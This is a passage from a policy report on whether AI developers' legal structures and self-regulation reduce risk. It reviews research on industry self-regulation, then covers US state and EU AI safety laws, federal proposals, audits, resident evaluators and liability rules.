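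In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says the more effective programmes share pressure from regulators or campaigners, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care introduced outside certification in 2002, so both studies describe its weaker early version. AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, but for most of its history it has looked more like early Responsible Care in its intensity of competition and lack of compulsory outside checks.

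### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or reduces penalties for companies that discover, report and correct their violations. Researchers can use this policy to study how officials respond to self-regulation and whether the companies deserve that response.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated a company's voluntary report of violations as a sign that it was policing itself well, and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. The companies that reported violations and promised to police themselves later complied better and polluted less. Toffel and Short conclude that the lighter treatment was justified.

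In an earlier version of the research, from 2008, Toffel and Short found strong evidence that self-policing reduced accidental releases of toxic chemicals at plants with a clean record, and that regulators eased off at those plants. They found no evidence of either effect at plants with a history of violations. Regulators seem to have considered a plant's record as well as its confession and its promise to police itself.

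Part of the improvement could come from fewer inspections. If regulators inspect a company less often because it reported itself, its record will improve even if nothing at the plant has changed. For example, if an inspector has a one-in-four chance of finding a violation on each visit, four visits a year will find an average of one violation a year, while two visits a year will find an average of one every two years. Accidental releases are better evidence because they do not depend on an inspector's visit, although somebody still has to report them.

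Selection is a problem here too. A company may report a violation because it has just hired a stricter safety manager, who would have cleaned up the plant anyway. The reports are also often trivial, since more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned paperwork rather than pollution. A company could report a late form in the hope that inspectors would not look for a leak.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies keep their promises to police themselves. They followed American plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were much less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build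 on companies' good intentions where they exist but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The finding about surveillance creates a dilemma for regulators, because if they reward a promise by watching less, they remove one of the conditions that make companies keep it. Close surveillance may coincide with other local pressures, so its own effect could be smaller than it looks. Still, a regulator who wants to reward a cooperative company would probably do better to reduce its fines than to stop inspecting it.

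The EPA also rewarded companies for something quite specific, reporting their own violations. A company that does this discloses a fact it could have kept quiet, and an inspector can check whether it fixed the problem. A developer discloses nothing about its models by becoming a PBC, so the closest equivalent in AI would be reporting its own failed safety tests and near misses.

### Forestalling laws and softening penalties

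Companies may also restrain themselves to keep legislators from acting. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this behavior and shows that it can benefit the public.

Suppose a law against pollution would be worth 10 to the people who live near a factory, but organising and lobbying for it would cost them 6. They would gain 4 overall, so they lobby. If the factory first makes voluntary cuts worth 5 to them, the law would add only another 5. That is less than the cost of lobbying, so they don't lobby. They gain 5 instead of 4, and the factory avoids a stricter law.

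The factory in this example makes cuts because its neighbours could organise. If organising cost them only 1, the factory would have to offer cuts worth at least 9 to prevent it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett therefore expected companies to restrain themselves more where people could organise more easily. They compared American states and found that toxic emissions fell more where more people belonged to conservation groups. Those states may have differed in other ways, such as having managers who cared more about the environment, so the comparison supports the model but doesn't prove it.

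The neighbours in the example know what the voluntary cuts are worth. If they believed the cuts were worth 5 when the true value was 1, they would still stay at home, and they would end up with 1 when a law would have left them with 4. People can measure a chimney's emissions, at least in principle. They would find it far harder to measure how much a trust or a PBC charter reduces the danger from an AI model, so a weak structure could forestall a law that would have protected them better.

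A good reputation may also help a company after it has broken the law. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) studied American cases against companies that had bribed foreign officials. Companies with better ratings for social responsibility received more lenient settlements, even after the researchers allowed for the details of the bribery. Charitable giving and green policies do not make a bribe less corrupt, so Hong and Liskovich think a favourable impression of the company influenced prosecutors.

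The leniency could have a better reason, since responsible companies may cooperate more with investigators or have stronger controls against a repeat, and prosecutors can see this more easily than researchers can. But the result is still a warning for AI. If Hong and Liskovich are right, prosecutors rewarded companies for seeming generally virtuous, and a legal form that mentions humanity in its charter is well suited to creating that impression. The EPA's experience is more encouraging, because environmental officials rewarded companies for disclosing violations and took account of their records.

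### What carries over to AI

The nursing-home results are the best evidence that corporate form affects conduct, but they apply less directly to AI companies than they may seem to. The nonprofit homes could not pay out their profits to anyone, which is a stricter limit than OpenAI Group or Anthropic has. Both companies can pay profits to shareholders, who have the usual reasons to want higher profits.

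The people at risk also differ. Nursing-home residents are customers, often with relatives who visit and can complain, whereas many of the people an AI model might harm are more like those who live downwind of a chemical plant. Responsible Care is therefore the closer parallel, and it failed to reduce pollution as long as members checked their own compliance.

Researchers can't easily learn from experience when disasters are rare. They could detect a 9% difference in pressure ulcers because pressure ulcers are common. Suppose, by contrast, that one legal form carries a 1% risk of a serious AI accident each year and another carries 2%. To have a good chance of telling them apart, a researcher would need about 2,300 years of operation under each form, or 460 years with five developers of each kind.

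For the same reason, regulators cannot copy the EPA's habit of trusting companies with clean records. A careful developer with a 2% annual risk of disaster has a 90% chance of getting through five years without one, while a careless developer with a 6% risk has a 73% chance. If a regulator starts out 50% confident that a developer is the careful kind, five years without a disaster should raise that confidence to only 55%.

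A modest benefit from a legal form would still be worth having when the possible harm is enormous, but it would be a poor reason to relax other safeguards. For example, if a developer has a 2% annual risk of causing such harm and its structure cuts that risk by 9%, as nonprofit ownership may do for pressure ulcers, the risk falls to 1.82%. If outside inspections would cut any developer's risk by 30%, an ordinary company that also starts at 2% would have a risk of 1.4% under inspection. Excusing the first developer from inspection because of its structure would therefore leave it more dangerous than the ordinary company.

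Smaller failures happen often enough to study. Developers run thousands of safety tests, and their models sometimes break rules without doing serious damage. If developers had to report these events in a standard way, and outsiders could check the reports, a regulator could build a record within months without waiting for a disaster. Researchers could then examine whether developers with unusual structures fix problems faster or hold back more launches after a bad test. They would have many decisions to study from each company, though still only a few companies to compare.

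## Official records: how governments have treated the structures

No government appears to have offered AI developers easier treatment in return for an unusual legal form, as American environmental officials did for companies that reported their own violations. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union based their main AI safety rules on the size of a developer and its models, and the rules apply to Anthropic, which has a trust, in the same way as to Meta.

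### What brings a developer under the rules

The three state laws share much of their wording. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests.

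New York and Illinois define a developer broadly enough to include partnerships, trusts, corporations and any other nongovernmental organisation, so a company could not escape either state's law by becoming a nonprofit. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and the research consortium Empire AI, but being controlled by a charity would not qualify OpenAI for that exemption. A nonprofit laboratory that gave its models away might stay below the revenue threshold, but so would an ordinary startup with no sales.

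Lawmakers' concessions concerned developers' size and costs. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York originally identified large developers by computing power and later switched to revenue.

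The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer gives the model away. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Those who sign agree to make somebody responsible for overseeing these risks, such as a board committee or an independent body. A committee like the OpenAI Foundation's could presumably fill that role, but so could one at an ordinary company.

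| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Lighter duties for a PBC or nonprofit | No | No | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

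Computing power and revenue are much easier to check than the strength of a trust, and a developer can't easily fake them. But a company that learns to build dangerous models with less computing power could fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether the definitions still cover the right developers.

### Which voluntary practices became compulsory

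The California and New York laws state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them gave enough consistent information. Lawmakers therefore required large developers to write, publish and follow a document explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and use outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

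In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, a company can prevent a law by restraining itself first. AI developers' self-regulation did not prevent the laws, but it probably influenced their content, since the laws still let developers choose their own risk thresholds.

A developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. It can change the framework, for example by removing a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

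The frameworks must also describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure people follow them, which could turn part of a voluntary structure into a legal duty. If OpenAI's framework said that the Foundation's safety committee reviews every major release, releasing a model without that review would probably break the law. The company could avoid this risk by describing the committee vaguely or leaving it out.

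California also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Developers must share these reports with their directors at least once a quarter, though a report need not go to any director accused in it. OpenAI's directors had no such legal guarantee in 2023, when they doubted what Sam Altman was telling them. A quarterly report would arrive too late to stop a launch two weeks away, but staff with reasonable cause to believe the danger is serious can also go straight to the state's attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law does not entitle them to see the reports.

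All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company might now face a financial penalty if it told the public that its trust would stop any dangerous release while knowing that the trustees could not.

The state attorneys general enforce these rules. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets safety staff sue over retaliation. Unlike Delaware's PBC statute, these laws let a public official take any large developer to court over safety, whatever its legal form. But the fines are small compared with developers' revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days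 of revenue.

Outsiders will not learn much from the incident reports that the states collect. Most incidents that developers have to report involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, which leaves out many near misses. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised totals. A researcher could not use those totals to find out whether developers with unusual structures have fewer accidents.

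### What the states ask about ownership

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, after the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That law and the Illinois one come closest to requiring disclosure of corporate structure, because both make large developers file a statement of who owns them. A privately held company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta, and Anthropic's seven founders together own about the same share of their company. Neither he nor the founders would have to be named unless the states count votes as well as ownership.

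A developer must update its statement when the facts in it change materially, but neither state's list of required facts includes legal form. A company that gave up its benefit status, as xAI did in 2024, but kept the same name, address and owners might have nothing to update. Officials in both states can require more information than the laws list, so they could probably ask about legal form and voting power without new legislation.

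A developer's legal form has mattered mainly because it gave regulators more power over the company, rather than because it earned the company lighter treatment. California and Delaware could negotiate with OpenAI over its 2025 restructuring because a charity controlled the company. They could not have done the same with Meta, which no charity controls.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

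The federal government has relied on promises so far. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

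The six companies are a PBC with a trust, a PBC under a nonprofit, three ordinary corporations that their founders control (Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX) and a chipmaker, Nvidia. All six have the same deadlines, which awkwardly require them to choose their auditors before the minimum standards are settled. An auditor could still begin by examining how a company makes decisions. But the accord is voluntary, so it is a form of self-regulation, and a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

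Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model but would not set binding federal safety standards for every developer to meet.
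- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

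A fourth proposal, the "Great American AI Act", is a discussion draft by one legislator from each party. It would have the federal government license private organisations to audit large developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has passed a law ordering officials to study the same idea.

### Whether caution brings hostility

Anthropic warned investors in its filing to go public that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It said it might face investigations or selective enforcement, and that the government might treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. It still expected to continue its political advocacy.

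After Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in February 2026, Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, boasted in a June post that it had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" (Fortune, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it.

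The government also has a case, because a military customer can reasonably prefer a supplier that allows any lawful use of its product to avoid negotiating with a company over its own actions. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. The courts have therefore not settled whether the government punished Anthropic for its views or made a legitimate procurement decision.

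The filing is weaker evidence of hostility than the court case. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn investors about changes in policy. Investors can sue a company for hiding a risk but rarely for listing too many, and Anthropic's list took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. The administration also included Anthropic in its September accord, the same month Trump mocked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "perfect little angel".

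Officials objected to Anthropic's limits on military use and its views on regulation, and none of this hostility seems to have been about its legal form. An ordinary corporation could have set the same limits and held the same views. A developer that quietly set up a trust and stayed out of politics might have avoided the dispute.

Moderate political hostility can make a signal of caution more credible. In the earlier numerical example, a sincere founder lost 4 by adopting the form and gained 10, and an insincere one with a 25% chance of escape expected to lose 9, so both adopted it. Suppose hostility adds 3 to each founder's loss. The sincere founder now loses 7 and still adopts the form, while the insincere one would expect to lose 12 and does not, so the form again distinguishes the two. If hostility adds 7 instead, the sincere founder would lose 11, and nobody adopts the form. If a government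 punishes visible caution harshly enough, sincere and insincere developers will therefore look alike.

### Why developers are asking for binding rules

Some people inside AI companies have asked governments for help pacing AI development, which the companies' own structures do not provide. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

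In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests, often by keeping competitors out.

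One can read these calls as an admission that self-governance is not enough. That reading fits Anthropic's argument for giving up its unilateral promise to pause, which was that restraint by one developer does little if the others carry on. A trust or nonprofit cannot solve that problem because it has power over only one company. Developers cannot easily solve it by agreeing to slow down, since such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law. A law can bind all of them without requiring them to make such an agreement.

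But a leading developer could also gain from such a law. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, but only about 0.015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The threshold spares small startups, so the burden would be heaviest for medium-sized companies trying to catch up. Incumbents also tend to have more influence over the law's details, because officials need their technical advice.

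The waiting period could help or hurt the leader, depending on how the law defines a "much stronger" model. If the law compares a new model with the best model anywhere, only the leader waits, and a rival six months behind could close up to half the gap during a 90-day wait. If it compares the new model with the developer's own previous model, every developer waits and the leader keeps its lead. Amodei's opponents would have a stronger case if he pressed for the second definition without a good safety reason.

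The two readings can both be true, as the OpenAI founders' emails suggest, since people can believe in a cause and also expect to benefit from it. In any case, a developer risks little by calling for regulation in general terms. It would give much better evidence of sincerity by backing a specific bill that would cost it more than its rivals, or by opposing an amendment that would save it money. The MONITOR Act would be a good test, because requiring approval before release would most burden the companies that release the most advanced models.

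The charge of regulatory capture is an argument about how to write rules as well as an argument against having them. Lawmakers can accept a developer's account of the problem but reject its preferred solution, or they can adopt the solution and set the thresholds themselves.

### Outside audits

Governments could also make the voluntary structures easier to check, for example by requiring independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require them of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with California's and New York's rules and parts of the EU's, which mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

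The Illinois bill, in a version from before the governor signed it, bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the audit's result. The bill therefore requires every large developer to have disinterested auditors, but it does not require disinterested overseers. Auditors must also assess a company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of safety have real authority. That would give an auditor a reason to ask whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever delayed a release, or whether Anthropic's trustees see test results in time to act on them.

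The main objection is that the audit checks compliance with rules the developer mostly wrote. If a framework requires two days of testing before each launch, a company that tests for two days passes, even if adequate testing would have taken two months. The law firm Akerman says the Illinois approach resembles securities regulation, in which the state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. Disclosure works for investors, who can decline to buy the shares, but people who might be harmed by a dangerous model cannot opt out.

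The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A public agency could assign auditors to avoid this. Qualified auditors may also be scarce, although MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves about a year and a half to build expertise.

### Evaluators inside the company

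An annual audit reviews past events, so it would probably miss a board's vote to launch a model within two weeks. On-site evaluators could see the safety staff's memo before the vote. They could also record disputes that never become public, which would help show whether a trust or a safety committee has any effect. Both Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act include such evaluators, and Anthropic has said it would accept them.

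Evaluators who spend years with a company's staff may come to share their outlook or hope to work there. Giving more people access to a model also creates more chances for someone to steal or leak it. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests that a government hostile to a developer could also use resident evaluators to gather information against it or delay its products. Using evaluators from an agency with some independence from the White House would reduce that risk, as would a right to appeal to a court. But without the power to delay a launch, evaluators might only be able to observe it.

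### Notice before a change of form

A law could require developers to notify a regulator and the public several months before changing their legal form or their overseers' powers. OpenAI has already promised to notify California and Delaware of major governance changes, so the law would extend an existing arrangement to other companies. It would impose little burden, and it would have prevented xAI from giving up its benefit status unnoticed for more than a year.

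Advance notice would also make a legal form a more reliable signal of a founder's sincerity. If it let critics block enough conversions to cut an insincere founder's chance of escape from 25% to 15%, the expected cost in the same example would rise from 9 to 10.2. That exceeds the benefit of 10, so the insincere founder would not adopt the form.

Even with notice, however, critics may have no legal way to stop a plan. A company that urgently needs money could lose investors during the notice period. Founders might also avoid unusual structures if only those required notice, so the duty should probably apply to any large developer that changes who controls it. Even then, it would miss informal changes in control, such as a new supply contract, which can shift power over a company without changing its charter.

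### Certification in exchange for limited liability

Licensed private organisations could certify developers that meet a safety standard, and the law could then limit what a certified developer has to pay if its model causes harm. This would give companies a financial reason to accept inspection, and it would reward conduct that someone has checked, which a lighter rule for PBCs would not. Private certifiers might keep up with the technology better than a government agency can, and the government could withdraw a careless certifier's licence.

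The argument against limiting certified developers' liability is that the fear of paying damages gives them a reason to be careful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million safety measure would cut the chance to 0.4%. For a developer that has to pay for all the harm, the measure reduces expected damages by $60 million, so it is worth adopting. If certification limits liability to $5 billion, the reduction is only $30 million, and the developer has no financial reason to adopt the measure. The certifier would have to require it, and developers can choose a certifier that doesn't.

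The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for more. But Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, Nolan reports. A developer that caused a disaster of that size would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so a cap on liability would mainly weaken its incentive to prevent accidents small enough for it to pay for.
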